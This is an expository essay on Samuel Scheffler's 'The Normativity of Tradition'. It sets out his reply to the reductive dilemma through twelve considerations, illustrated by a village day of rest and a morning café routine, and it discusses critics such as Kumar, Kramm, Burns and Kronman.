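# Samuel Scheffler's "The Normativity of Tradition" and valuing across generations

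## The essay and the puzzle it answers

In "The Normativity of Tradition," an essay in moral philosophy, Samuel Scheffler asks how a tradition can give people a good reason to act. Many people fast, keep a holiday or bury their dead in a certain way because a tradition calls for it, and they cite the tradition when asked why. Their answer is puzzling because the age of a practice does not seem to count for anything by itself, and if the practice also serves a worthwhile purpose, that purpose looks like reason enough. Scheffler thinks that tradition counts all the same, and he offers twelve considerations to show how, five of them about people's relation to time.

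Scheffler, born in 1951, is an American moral and political philosopher. He taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1977 to 2008 and then moved to New York University. Much of his work deals with a conflict that Porter (2011) describes in a review of *Equality and Tradition*: a person's own projects and relationships give them powerful reasons to act, but so do everyone else's.

The essay is chapter 11 of the twelve in Scheffler's collection *Equality and Tradition* (2010). The book begins with what it is to value something and moves on to equality, terrorism, immigration and toleration. The chapter on tradition follows one on immigration and culture. Kumar (2018) reports in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* that Scheffler thinks cultural values reduce to moral, religious or philosophical ones, so culture is not a separate source of reasons. Scheffler does not treat tradition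 in the same way, though one might expect him to.

The essay seems to have drawn little notice at first, since Porter, who admires the book, discusses eight of its other chapters without mentioning this one. Kumar later wrote a full article about it that is sympathetic but critical.

### Reasons, and reasons of tradition

Philosophers call a question normative when it concerns what people have reason to do, believe or feel, rather than what they actually do, believe or feel. Russell gives everyday examples of reasons in a review of T. M. Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons*. Footprints at the water's edge are a reason to believe that someone walked there recently, and a broken arm is a reason to see a doctor. A reason in this sense counts in favour of something, though other reasons may outweigh it. It differs from a cause, since a bad night may explain why someone snapped at a colleague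 without counting in favour of snapping.

Scheffler uses the term "traditional reasons", or "reasons of tradition", for the reasons people see themselves as having to do something because a tradition calls for it. He introduces the term in the essay's opening lines, which a University of Notre Dame teaching page, *Scheffler*, reprints along with other abridged excerpts. A shopkeeper who closes on the Sabbath because her tradition calls for rest that day sees herself as having such a reason. If she closes because Saturdays are slow, her reason is not a traditional one.

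Scheffler uses "tradition" to mean a set of beliefs, customs, teachings, values, practices and procedures that passes from generation to generation. The participants see one another as collaborators in a shared enterprise. Kumar notes that Scheffler sets aside looser uses of the word, such as a "family tradition" that may not outlast the people who began it.

### The reductive dilemma

Scheffler calls one argument that traditions supply no reasons the "reductive dilemma". There are two accounts, in this argument, of what the shopkeeper is doing when she closes for the Sabbath, and the tradition doesn't supply a reason in either.

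On the first account, she rests on that day simply because people before her rested on it. But the mere fact that people have acted in some way is no reason to keep acting that way. If it were, every act that anyone has ever performed, including robbery, would give us a reason to perform a similar one, which seems absurd. The principle would also give us reasons both to work and to rest on Saturdays, since on any given Saturday in the past some people worked and others rested.

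A defender of tradition might reply that only long and widespread repetition counts, but would then have to explain why length and spread matter. The natural answers, such as that the practice has proved itself or that many people now depend on it, rely on something besides repetition.

The second account starts from the observation that most traditions embody values, principles or ideals. Perhaps the shopkeeper rests because rest is good for people, or because a life should have room for worship and family. These are respectable reasons for closing a shop, but they do not come from the tradition. Someone who has never heard of the Sabbath has the same reasons to rest, and could do so on any day of the week. If the values supply the reasons, mentioning the tradition adds nothing and is, in Scheffler's word, "otiose".

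So the appeal to tradition is either no reason at all or an indirect way of citing some other reason. The sceptic can accept that the shopkeeper may have other good reasons to close on Saturdays, but denies that the tradition itself gives her one. Scheffler believes that people do act on reasons whose force they ascribe to the authority of a tradition. If the dilemma is sound, all of these people misunderstand their own reasons.

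The University of Notre Dame's commentary accompanying the excerpts presents the argument differently. It objects to the first account on the grounds that people have dropped many things they used to do, so the past cannot explain why they keep up certain traditions. This replaces a question about justification with one about causes. Scheffler's objection concerns what past conduct could give people reason to do, so it would stand even if nobody had ever abandoned a custom.

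Scheffler accepts much of the dilemma, agreeing that repetition alone is no reason and that a reason which applies equally to everyone, inside the tradition or outside it, is not a traditional one. But he rejects the assumption that these are the only options. To defeat the argument, he needs considerations that depend on the tradition actually existing and that give its participants reasons outsiders may lack.

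### Valuing a thing and believing it valuable

Part of his reply draws on the book's first chapter, "Valuing", in which he distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. He summarised the account again two years later in the Tanner Lectures that he gave at Berkeley, *The Afterlife* (2012). Valuing, on this view, is a cluster of attitudes with four parts. Someone who values a thing:

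- believes that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- is open to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
- tends to experience those emotions as merited;
- tends to treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates the account with opera. A person who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile, and feels ecstasy at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. The person sees these feelings as fitting and gives opera some priority when making plans.

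A person can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Kubala borrows an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which someone judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable but has no emotional or practical investment in them. This is not irrational, because people have limited time and feeling to give but no such limit on how many things they can recognise as valuable.

The distinction matters to the second half of the dilemma because two people can agree about the merits of the Sabbath and still differ in what they see reason to do. A visitor may think the Sabbath is a fine institution but keep working through it. Scheffler says that someone who values the tradition may well see the fact that it calls for an act as a reason to perform that act, and that seeing things this way may be part of valuing the tradition.

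This alone will not satisfy a sceptic, and probably should not, because treating a fact as a reason does not make it one. The account of valuing describes the adherent's outlook well but leaves open whether that outlook is correct. Scheffler needs his other considerations to help answer that question.

Kubala objects instead to the first item on the list. He describes a man named Rafael who thinks professional sport is worthless, but who spends the summer of 2008 in Munich and gets caught up in football's European Championship. Rafael plans his time around matches, is dejected when Germany loses the final, and finds his dejection appropriate. He still denies that following football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing that it is valuable.

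Kubala points out that if Rafael did hold the belief somewhere beneath the surface, the only evidence for it would be the feelings and habits it is supposed to accompany. The case seems to me coherent enough to be possible, and many people keep up customs in much the same spirit. But it does little to weaken the argument about tradition, because that argument relies on the fourth item, the readiness to treat facts about a thing as reasons, which Rafael has in full.

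The four conditions describe noninstrumental valuing, which is valuing a thing for its own sake. Scheffler contrasts this with valuing something "solely as a means to some independently specified end". The word "solely" matters because one can value the same thing in both ways, as Tenen notes in *The Journal of Ethics*. A woman who enjoys the calm that the Sabbath brings her may also value it for its own sake. As a test, Kubala suggests that if we value something only as a means, we would give it up without any sense of loss once the same benefits were available elsewhere. Someone who wants only the calm would willingly exchange the Sabbath for a meditation class that provided it equally well.

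This distinction and the reductive dilemma raise separate questions. The dilemma is about whether a tradition makes any difference to people's reasons. It could make a difference merely by being useful. If a whole town already rests on Saturday, a resident who wants company has a reason to rest then rather than on Tuesday. That reason depends on the town's practice, but it does not give the resident a reason to value the practice for its own sake. Scheffler can therefore defeat the dilemma without proving what Kumar asks him to prove, that valuing tradition for its own sake is rational.

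### Why Scheffler takes up the question

Scheffler gives two motives for the inquiry besides answering the sceptic. The first is political. Modern societies contain many traditions and have to decide how to accommodate them. Liberal societies have long attached special significance to normative diversity, his term for differences in people's moral and religious outlooks and in their ideas of a good life. How they should respond to a diversity of traditions may depend on what force traditional reasons have. If the sceptic were right, a request for time off work for a festival would have to rest on some moral or religious conviction, or else count as a request to indulge a habit. If traditional reasons have some force of their own, societies also have to consider claims based on tradition itself.

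Scheffler's second motive is to understand how people's concerns extend through time. People care about their own pasts and futures, but also about events before their birth and after their death. Philosophers often explain attachment to a community or nation by a wish to belong to something larger than oneself, and Scheffler leaves open whether that wish also explains these concerns. He thinks their temporal side is poorly understood and hopes that studying tradition will help explain it. The same interest led to his 2012 lectures on how much it matters to people that others will live after them.

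The political motive has a longer history in his work. Scheffler's *Conceptions of Cosmopolitanism* (1999) discusses the idea that people are citizens of the world before they are members of any smaller group. He distinguishes two strands of this idea, one about justice and the other about culture and the self, and argues that each has a more and a less plausible version. The versions differ in the standing they give to particular relationships and group memberships.

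Kumar describes the resulting range of views. At one end, traditionalists put loyalty to their own nation, community or tradition ahead of any responsibility to human beings in general. At the other, the cosmopolitans whom Scheffler calls "extreme" or "freewheeling" hold that allegiance to a culture, a tradition or even a family must be justified in terms of world citizenship, and that people do best when they draw on many traditions without settling in one.

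Scheffler had two objections to the freewheeling view. People who never settle in a tradition cannot use the institutional and psychological resources it offers. And enthusiasm for mixing cultures in new ways can hide the fact that traditions disappear in the process, and valuable forms of life disappear with them.

Scheffler did not side with the traditionalists either. He held that people are free to leave the tradition they were born into and can flourish without it. Those who stay do nothing blameworthy, and they can have special responsibilities to fellow members, so long as these do not infringe on the interests of humanity in general. He called this position "traditionalism with a cosmopolitan inflection". It gives inherited ties some weight of their own, but it does not explain in any detail what a person gains from following a tradition, or why a tradition should be a source of reasons.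 The 2010 essay takes up these questions. Kumar reads it as a defence of the earlier position, though Scheffler does not present it as one.

### What he does not ask

Near the end of the essay, Scheffler identifies two questions he has not tried to answer. The first is whether traditional reasons can ever be binding or obligatory, which he says needs careful investigation. The second is how a person has to be related to a tradition for it to give them reasons, for example whether being born into it is enough or whether they have to embrace it.

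The first limit matters more for reading the essay fairly. A reason to do something is different from a duty to do it. A friend's recommendation is a reason to see a film, but nobody does wrong by staying at home. The shopkeeper may likewise have a real reason from tradition to close on the Sabbath without being obliged to, and other reasons may outweigh it. The essay does not show that people who give up a tradition do anything wrong.

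Kumar takes the restriction further and reads Scheffler as explaining only why people follow traditions, which leaves open whether they are right to. But Scheffler claims more in his closing summary, where he writes that the existence of a tradition gives its participants reasons they would not otherwise have. Such reasons count in favour of acting, whether or not anyone is bound to act.

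## A shared day of rest: seven reasons to follow a tradition

Scheffler answers the sceptic with a list of considerations that may give people reason to follow a tradition. He labels the first seven convention, habit, wisdom, guidance, value, loyalty and integrity. He illustrates convention with a common day of rest, such as the Sabbath, and the same example can illustrate the other six. We can imagine a village of ten households that all stop work on Saturday, as their great-grandparents did, and ask how each consideration gives a household a reason to rest that day, and whether the household would still have that reason if the tradition had never existed.

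### Convention and habit

Conventions help people coordinate. The philosopher David Lewis describes them as regularities that arise when people repeatedly face situations in which they do best by fitting their choices to one another's. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, objects that this account requires people to understand too much about their own situation, and defines conventions instead as rules that promote some goal by coordinating behaviour. The villagers' rule of resting on Saturday fits Smit's definition. They may believe that they rest because God commanded it and never think about coordination, but the rule still brings them together.

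As an invented example, suppose ten households each want one free day a week and would like company on it. If each picks a day at random, a household can expect one-seventh of the other nine, or about 1.3 households, to share its day, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that nobody else will be free. Under the custom, all nine others are free.

The value of rest and company gives the villagers a reason to share a day off, but it gives them no reason to choose Saturday over Tuesday until others keep Saturday. This reason to rest on Saturday therefore depends on the practice. The practice doesn't have to be old, since a rule the village adopted last month would give the same reason if everyone followed it. Scheffler allows for this by saying that almost any well-established convention is a tradition in an extended sense.

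Some customs coordinate people to no useful purpose. Scheffler describes a community in which everyone goes to the beach on the same holiday. Most people enjoy the outing on balance, but they would enjoy it more if they went on different days, because the shared date causes heavy traffic and crowded beaches. If ten families each went once a week, the custom would again raise the average number of other families each one finds there from 1.3 to nine, but here every extra family makes the day worse.

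Scheffler calls this a collective habit. It saves people from having to deliberate each time, because they know from past years that the outing works well enough. Past success is a "defeasible guide", meaning that people can set it aside when they have good reason to. In *Four epistemic reasons to consult religious traditions*, Kramm applies the point to Friday prayer, which lets practising Muslims find spiritual consolation without first working out what to do.

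The benefits of habit depend less on tradition than the benefits of convention do. A family could save the same effort with a routine of its own, such as a picnic on the first Sunday in June. A shared habit mainly helps people who don't yet know what suits them, because they can learn from what others have tried.

### Wisdom and guidance

Another reason to follow a tradition is its wisdom. Scheffler thinks a long-standing tradition can hold more experience and judgment than anyone could gather in a lifetime. Perhaps the villagers cook on Friday, put off arguments about money until Sunday and let the doctor work. A household without the tradition might need years to discover which of these rules matter. A newcomer may do well to follow all of them before knowing what each is for.

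This reason depends on the tradition, because somebody had to accumulate the experience. But people outside the tradition can also benefit from that experience. Kramm separates practical reasons for maintaining a tradition from epistemic reasons (reasons to do with knowledge) for consulting one. People consult a tradition when they look in it for resources that help with a present problem, and they can do this without taking part. For example, a trade union negotiating over working hours could learn a good deal from the village and then ask for Wednesdays off.

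The villagers need a further reason to keep the Sabbath rather than just study it. One possible reason comes from the conservative writers discussed in *Conservatism* (Burns 2020), who hold that much of what a tradition passes on is practical knowledge, learned by imitation and repeated practice. Someone with the recipe and all the ingredients may still be unable to cook the meal. If resting well is a skill of this kind, the union will not learn it from a description.

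A tradition's age is weak evidence that it contains any wisdom. Kramm points out that handing a teaching down faithfully cannot help if it was useless to begin with. Having stood the test of time is better evidence, provided that the tradition's defenders did not shield it from testing and that it is as old as they say. The historian Eric Hobsbawm showed that many supposedly ancient traditions are fairly recent. Kramm also gives some weight to signs that successive generations learned from one another and changed the practice accordingly.

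Burns makes the bolder claim that some beliefs about what people ought to do amount to knowledge even when people hold them purely out of deference to their society's traditions. Burns assumes reliabilism, the view that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a process that usually gets things right. Burns holds that cultural evolution, in which customs spread or die out as people copy one another, tends to preserve rules that help meet human needs. Such rules often match what morality or prudence requires. If this is right, a villager may know that employers should leave Saturdays free even if custom is the villager's only basis for believing it.

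This would strengthen the case for wisdom, but on Burns's account human needs make the rule right, and the tradition only helps people discover that it is. A villager who understood those needs directly could manage without the tradition. Scheffler needs at least some considerations in which the tradition does more than inform people of reasons they already had.

One of these reasons is guidance. Values such as rest and charity are abstract, and Scheffler observes that they are not "self-interpreting". They also leave much undecided. Someone who accepts a duty to give to charity still has to decide when to give, and may find that freedom a burden, so a tradition that fixes the time helps. The village's custom likewise settles when to rest, for how long, and whether mending a fence counts as work. Even a household on a remote farm, with no neighbours to coordinate with, would benefit from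 this guidance. Without the tradition, it would still have a reason to rest, but it would have to work out for itself what rest involved, and might keep putting it off.

### Value, loyalty and integrity

People can also value a tradition somewhat as they value a library, a cathedral or a museum, as a store of human knowledge, creativity and achievement. This may give a reason to rest to villagers who value the tradition, but not to a visitor who merely admires it. Without the tradition, there would be no such store to value.

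Loyalty concerns particular people. A villager whose grandmother rested on Saturdays and cared about it may have a reason to do the same, because he can express his loyalty to her that way. Nobody has a reason to rest on Saturdays just because strangers once did. Many traditions also teach loyalty as a value, which strengthens one of people's motives for following them. Scheffler calls such traditions "self-reinforcing".

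People can have reasons of loyalty where there is no tradition. For example, the grandson might also keep up his grandmother's habit of feeding the ducks. But if she cared about the Sabbath, he cannot honour that by resting on whichever day he likes.

Integrity can give a person a reason to follow the tradition she was raised in. Traditions usually stand for something, and a person shaped by one may come to stand for the same things. A villager may know that she is free to give up the values of the Sabbath and still feel that without them she would be "unrecognizable to herself", a phrase Kumar quotes from Scheffler. She has this reason to keep the Sabbath because it helped to form her. If she had learned similar values from parents who followed no tradition, acting with integrity would require something different of her.

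### How the seven answer the dilemma

The seven considerations are meant to give the villagers reasons to follow their tradition other than the two in the reductive dilemma: mere repetition and a value that gives everyone the same reason.

The first half of the dilemma fails if something about the practice matters besides its having happened before. For the villagers, it also matters that their neighbours are resting now, that earlier trials went well, that people learned from those trials, and that someone they loved cared about the day. None of this is true of a robbery that a stranger committed a century ago, so the villagers need not accept the absurd principle that every past act calls for repetition. They also have no matching reason to work on Saturdays because other people once did, since those people were not coordinating with the villagers or handing anything on to them.

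The second half of the dilemma fails if the villagers have reasons that outsiders lack. Rest is good for everyone, but only someone in the village gains nine companions by resting on Saturday, and only the grandson has this grandmother to honour. One such reason is enough to refute the dilemma, so Scheffler does not need all seven considerations to succeed, and the one based on convention seems secure.

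A sceptic might reply that everyone has reason to join in useful arrangements and to be loyal to the people they love, and that the village's tradition is perhaps merely a circumstance in which these general principles apply. That may be true, but the same holds for promises. Everyone has reason to keep promises in general, but without a particular promise, the person who made it would have no reason to turn up on Thursday. In the closing summary that the University of Notre Dame reprints, Scheffler denies only that traditional reasons derive "solely" from abstract values, so he can accept that such values are part of the explanation. The result is modest in one respect, since a tradition's existence can give people reasons without tradition being a special kind of authority.

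### Kumar's objection

Kumar grants that these considerations explain why people follow traditions, but argues that they do not show it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. He divides human flourishing into the elements that people value for their own sake, such as peace of mind and satisfying relationships, and the means of achieving them. He then asks whether tradition is an element or a means under each of Scheffler's considerations.

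Convention and habit seem to belong with the means, because company and saved effort are benefits a tradition provides. Guidance seems to belong there too, since advice on how to apply a value loses its importance if a culture gives up the value. In Kumar's view, accumulated experience is also a means. The present often differs from the past, so old experience is worth having only if it helps people judge new situations. Accumulation is not good in itself, because crimes accumulate too, and people need another standard for deciding what is worth keeping.

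Kumar considers a reply based on John Stuart Mill's observation that people who first want money for what it buys may come to want it for itself. Something similar might happen with tradition, but Kumar says someone would have to show that the cases are alike. Even then, the comparison would be awkward for Scheffler, since few people would call a miser's love of money rational.

The comparison with libraries is also open to doubt. Kumar thinks a library contains knowledge of lasting use, whereas a tradition is more like a record of practical compromises made in particular circumstances, often under the influence of political power. Even libraries may be valuable only because people can use them. The point about power seems to prove less than Kumar wants. Powerful and wealthy people also built cathedrals and filled museums, and we value these as achievements without supposing every decision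 behind them was rational.

Kumar objects to the appeal to loyalty by arguing that the grandson may value his grandmother for her own sake and the tradition only because of her. On integrity, he points out that people rarely identify with everything in a tradition. If a villager identifies only with its religious values, then those values are what matter to her, and the tradition becomes superfluous, as in the dilemma. People's sense of who they are also changes over time, and Kumar asks why their attachment to a tradition should survive the change.

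Most of these objections work against the claim Kumar has in mind, but the dilemma still fails, because a household has the practical benefit of nine companions only because the custom exists. Kumar says that his article is not a direct criticism of Scheffler.

Integrity is the exception, because Kumar argues that the dilemma itself defeats it. Whether it does depends on what the villager identifies with. If she identifies only with the value of rest, Tuesday would suit her equally well and the tradition adds nothing. If she identifies with keeping the Sabbath, the abstract value of rest leaves out part of what she stands for.

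Kumar also separates elements from means too strictly when he claims that a convention cannot be both. Friendship is part of a good life and also a means to other parts of it, such as help during an illness. A shared day of rest could be both in the same way.

The reply is still incomplete. If the villagers had only instrumental reasons, they ought to be willing to exchange their tradition for anything that served them equally well. Suppose the government makes Sunday the day of rest, and most of the village goes along. Convention now gives the villagers a reason to rest on Sunday, and habit and guidance probably will too before long. Some villagers would keep Saturday anyway, to their own disadvantage, and would think they were right to. Value, loyalty and integrity might justify them, but Kumar's request for a justification is strongest in this case.

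The extreme cosmopolitan, who sees no need to settle in any one tradition, can also use this gap. They can agree that traditions are useful and take part in each one for as long as it benefits them.

### Outdated and unjust customs

If six of the ten households take jobs in a city that rests on Sunday, each of the four that still keep Saturday has three others for company instead of nine. If more households stop, convention will eventually give the rest no reason to continue.

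Wisdom and habit also become weaker reasons, because past success is a guide only while conditions stay roughly the same. Kramm's example is the biblical rule of "an eye for an eye", which once limited blood feuds by confining a conflict to the people directly involved. But the idea of retaliation behind it does not fit a modern understanding of law and justice. Change weakens the reasons of value, loyalty and integrity less. People can still admire a cathedral after losing the faith of its builders, and the new jobs do not change what Saturday meant to the grandmother.

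An unjust custom affects the list differently. Suppose the ten households can rest only because their servants cook and carry all day and never have a day off. The reason from convention still applies in full, since each household has nine others for company.

Convention can even keep a bad practice going. Burns discusses an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who give duelling and foot-binding as examples. Many men who fought duels knew the practice was immoral, but the first to refuse faced disgrace. The first women to give up foot-binding had much poorer chances of marriage, in societies where unmarried women had bleak economic prospects. Each person had a reason to comply as long as others did, but that did not give everyone a reason to keep the practice alive.

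Injustice badly weakens wisdom as a reason to follow a tradition. Kramm notes that a tradition has not passed the test of time if its defenders silenced its critics, as the South African government did when it imprisoned Nelson Mandela for opposing apartheid. The villagers cannot have learned much from servants whose opinion they never asked. Habit becomes a danger because it lets people avoid thinking through something they ought to question.

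Buchanan and Powell conclude from their cases that cultural evolution does not tend to produce morally sound rules. This threatens Burns's thesis that deferring to tradition is a reliable way to learn what one ought to do. Burns replies that they have shown only that cultural evolution can produce bad traditions. To establish that deference is unreliable, they would have to show that bad traditions outnumber good ones.

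Burns adds that people overestimate the number of bad traditions when they hold every society to the same standard. The Na of southwestern China have no formal marriage, and children grow up in their mother's household, yet this arrangement may meet the same needs as a Western family. Burns does not extend this tolerance to untouchability or female genital mutilation, which frustrate needs all people have.

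A few terrible examples do not show that most traditions are bad, but Burns does not count how many are good or bad either. Even if most were good, the villagers' custom would still harm the servants. Once the villagers know whom their custom harms, they have better evidence about it than the general record of traditions could give them.

Loyalty and integrity may feel as strong as ever when a custom is unjust, but it is less clear whether they still provide reasons to follow it. Kramm says that the reasons for consulting a tradition have some weight but can be outweighed, for instance if the tradition discriminates against some of its own members. One could say the same about reasons for maintaining it.

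According to *Cruel Customs And The Conditional Value Of Tradition*, Faunalytics' summary of her work, the philosopher Paula Casal goes further in discussing whaling and bullfighting, arguing that good reasons to follow some traditions are not reasons to follow traditions in general, and that nobody has a duty to preserve traditions that violate basic interests. This suggests that a tradition has value only under certain conditions.

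On both views, the households should stop overworking their servants, but the views differ over what the grandson gives up. If the injustice outweighs his loyalty, he loses something he had a reason to keep. If the tradition's value depended on its being just, he never had such a reason. Scheffler's list is compatible with either view, because he says only that these considerations may count in favour of a tradition.

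The households could also change the custom instead of abandoning it. Kramm mentions that rabbinic training was once limited to men, and this changed in 1972 when a seminary ordained Sally Priesand, the first woman to become a Reform rabbi. The village could likewise give the servants Saturdays off and eat cold food that day. It would keep its common day and most of its rules, though some families might disagree about whether their grandparents would have approved.

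## The same coffee every morning: how tradition relates people to time

The other five considerations on Scheffler's list concern time, and he introduces them with an ordinary habit. A man goes to the same café every morning and orders the same coffee and pastry. He enjoys the regularity as well as the breakfast, and enjoys it a little more because the barista knows his "usual" without asking. In the excerpts reprinted by the University of Notre Dame, Scheffler asks why such sameness is pleasant and offers three tentative answers. All three are about personal routines, which people choose for themselves and which require no ancestors or community.

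### What a routine does for a person

The first answer rests on a contrast between space and time. People can move back and forth in space, but they move through time in one direction at one speed, and can influence only roughly when they stop. Scheffler thinks that people feel this lack of temporal mobility as a constraint, because the urge to revisit the past or see the future can be very strong. Memory and imagination are poor substitutes for going there, and the café routine is another modest substitute. Each visit is so like the ones before and after it that the regular can feel in touch with other stages of his life. Scheffler calls this "quasi-mobility", and claims only that the visits seem the same to the person making them.

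His second answer is about having a home. A home is a place that a person belongs in, has a claim to, and can return to. It is a small piece of a vast, impersonal universe that he can treat as his own. Time is just as vast, but nobody can settle in a favourite afternoon and go back to it at will, which is why Scheffler writes that "we are all homeless in time". The regular cannot return to last Tuesday's coffee, but he can set aside half past eight every morning, call it "my time", and come back to it tomorrow. Scheffler compares the result to a corridor running through the days.

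The third answer concerns the self. Since a person is directly aware only of the present, Scheffler asks what makes him confident that he existed before it and will exist after it. This is related to the question philosophers of personal identity ask about what makes someone today the same person as someone twenty years ago. By repeating acts that express his tastes and values, the regular creates a pattern in the world that he can take as evidence of his own persistence, and the barista confirms that evidence from outside.

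Scheffler describes the process as "self-fulfilling" and says that it confirms a sense people already have. The routine reassures someone who has little doubt that he existed yesterday, but it could not settle the matter for someone who seriously doubted it, because he would have to doubt his memory of yesterday's coffee too.

### When a tradition takes over from the routine

Suppose the regular also keeps the Sabbath. Resting every Saturday is a routine too, and it brings him the same three benefits. But his coffee routine will end when he dies, whereas people kept the Sabbath long before he was born and he expects others to keep it after his death. Because he shares the practice with them, his quasi-mobility now extends beyond his lifetime in both directions.

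The tradition also saves him from building a temporal home by himself. He had to choose his coffee time and protect it from early meetings, but a tradition already has a calendar of weekly rites, seasonal festivals and commemorations when he arrives. Scheffler thinks it is no accident that the great traditions do so much to organise time. Other people live by the same calendar, and Scheffler suggests that many find this comforting, much as many people prefer living with others to living alone.

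Another difference is that people who keep a tradition share it, whereas the barista recognises the regular's routine without sharing it. Kumar quotes Scheffler's view that public rites and celebrations strengthen these people's mutual recognition.

A private routine such as morning coffee can provide the first three benefits only within a person's own life, by connecting him with its other stages. To have contact with people who died before he was born, or who will live after he is dead, he needs a practice that they share with him.

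But Scheffler's account of this contact depends heavily on sameness. He says the participant's act is "in relevant respects indistinguishable" from what others did before her and will do after. Traditions change, and a woman who warms her Sabbath meal in an oven with a timer is not doing quite what her great-great-grandmother did. Whether the contact survives these changes depends on which respects are relevant, and the phrase leaves that open. Change is less of a problem for the next part of his account, because people can look after something by adapting it.

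### Heirs and custodians

In his 2012 lectures, Scheffler describes traditions as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the lifespan of any individual or generation. He thinks valuing a thing is very closely tied to wanting it to last. He calls this conservatism about value, and it has nothing to do with party politics. Death frustrates this disposition because the dead can no longer look after what they valued. People make wills for this reason, but a flourishing tradition has far greater resources than one person's estate. Those who join a tradition become part of what Scheffler, in the 2010 essay, calls a "custodial chain", a line of people who receive, keep and hand on what the tradition preserves.

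A person who belongs to a tradition is an heir to earlier people who kept its values alive, and those values now enrich his life. Scheffler adds that being both heir and custodian gives the person's life an importance it would not otherwise have. He can also think of the time before his birth as full of people who cared about the same things, rather than as an "eternal void".

When a person who follows a tradition looks forward, he is trying to make sure that what he values survives him. He can think of later generations as people who will share his values, so the future looks less like an endless stretch of his own nonexistence. In Scheffler's summary, looking back makes a person's life seem more significant, and looking forward makes his death seem less significant.

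That completes the five considerations about time. Taking part in a tradition may:

- compensate for people's lack of control over their movement through time;
- help them to domesticate time;
- assure them of their own reality as creatures who last through time;
- enhance the perceived significance of their lives;
- diminish the perceived significance of their deaths.

Together with the seven that the village's day of rest illustrated, they make twelve.

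On the fifth, Scheffler claims only that the chain preserves "things (other than ourselves) that we value". He does not claim, as the University of Notre Dame does in its commentary, that someone whose family carries on his traditions "lives past death" because parts of his identity continue to exist in the world. In 2012 he wrote that similar attachments, to a people or a nation, involve no false belief in one's own survival. They let a person think that he would still be socially at home if, contrary to fact, he survived. Scheffler admits that this is second best, since "only survival could give us all of what we want". If the Sabbath-keeper's great-grandchildren rest on Saturdays without knowing his name, the chain has still preserved what he valued, which is all Scheffler says it can do.

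### Burke's partnership and Kronman's flies

Edmund Burke, the politician and writer, described the generations similarly in his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He compared the living to tenants for life, who may use an estate but not ruin it. He thought that if each generation remade the state to suit itself, the generations would lose their connection to one another, and people would become "little better than the flies of a summer".

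Burke was talking about a whole society and what its living members owe to the dead and the unborn. Thomas Paine, his radical opponent, asked how there could be any obligation between two "nonentities", one out of existence and the other not yet in it, who can never meet. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, replies that people have interests that outlast their lives, including an interest in their projects continuing. He infers only a weak duty to the dead, which requires later generations to take a morally sound tradition into account and think carefully before dropping it, but not to follow it.

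Scheffler can largely avoid this dispute, because an heir's life may gain significance from what he inherits even if he owes the dead nothing. Scheffler also leaves open whether reasons of tradition are ever binding. The language of custodianship suggests duties, though, and by 2012 he was writing of "custodial responsibility".

In *Precedent and Tradition* (1990), Anthony Kronman, a law professor at Yale, uses Burke's image of flies to defend the practice of following precedent, in which judges decide a case a certain way because earlier judges decided similar cases that way. Flies inherit and bequeath nothing, so each generation starts at the same point as the last and repeats the same cycle. Human beings are animals too, but they also live among buildings, laws and poems that earlier people made.

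The things people make accumulate over generations, so medieval masons could start a cathedral that none of them would live to see finished. These things also decay unless people maintain them. Walls need mortar, and a legal system needs teachers who show newcomers how to interpret it. Kronman points out that people still own books of law and poetry that they can no longer read.

In Kronman's view, the generations are in debt to each other. We owe our predecessors for the world they built, and they depend on us to save it from ruin. We depend on our successors in the same way but cannot compel them. Kronman concludes that our only reason to trust them is the respect we freely show the past. This is weak evidence about what strangers will do in two hundred years, although children who watch their parents keep up a tradition may well learn to do the same.

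Kronman goes further than Scheffler by holding that the past has an authority of its own and that we should honour it for its own sake, because the culture we inherit makes us human. For him, the fact that judges decided a certain way before is itself an argument for deciding that way again. Scheffler denies that past conduct alone is ever a reason, and Kronman's argument does not seem strong enough to show otherwise. If culture needs upkeep, each generation must preserve a great deal, but it does not follow that any particular law or custom should be kept. Kronman accepts that respect for the past has limits, and he would need some other standard to say where they lie.

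Scheffler and Kronman also differ over what outlasts a person. Kronman values fame, which he describes as a human form of immortality that preserves the individual's identity. The idea that people live on through what they leave behind is closer to his view than to Scheffler's, because the custodians Scheffler describes may be entirely forgotten.

### Genes, families and foreign writers

Kumar objects that other things might relate people to time equally well. Anyone can reflect that they share genetic material with their ancestors and descendants, and if continuity is all that matters, that should be enough. Families also link the generations and give their members a sense of home in time. A tradition usually includes more people than a family, but Kumar asks why the number of people should matter.

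His last alternative is a chain drawn from many cultures. The freewheeling cosmopolitan may find her literary forebears on another continent and have friends and relatives in several countries. She can see herself as part of a chain that includes all of humanity.

One reply is that custodians have to do something, whereas people share genes with their ancestors without trying. Kumar rejects this, arguing that reproduction also takes effort, such as finding a mate.

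That seems to miss the purpose of the effort. Parents may go to great trouble to have a child, but they do not have to understand their genes, value them or teach them to anyone. A language or a liturgy disappears if people stop doing these things, as Kronman's unreadable books illustrate. A custodian also has some say in what to hand on and what to change, and does not need to have children. Scheffler said in 2012 that the relationships that give people a personal tie to the future are not limited to those with biological descendants. The genetic alternative therefore provides continuity without the custodianship on which Scheffler's fourth and fifth considerations depend.

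The reply works less well against the example of the family, where custodianship can be just as active. Parents teach children songs, recipes, a trade and how to behave at funerals. But a family that has done this for several generations looks very much like a small tradition, so it would be an instance of what Scheffler describes, not a threat to his account. Many families also pass down things they received from a larger tradition, such as a religion, and would have less to pass down without it.

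Kumar's cosmopolitan is the hardest case. If she only enjoys foreign novels, she is not yet a custodian. If she translates them, teaches them or writes in their manner, she is helping to keep something going, and it is hard to see why her chain should count for less because its links lie in different countries. She may lack a shared calendar, since no one else has quite her set of forebears and there is no common day on which to celebrate them. She can still have the significance that comes from inheriting and handing on, but with less of the shared home in time. Kumar is right that nothing in the custodial chain requires loyalty to a single tradition. That counts against traditionalists who demand such loyalty, but the 2010 essay can do without it.

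### Whether the link has to be real

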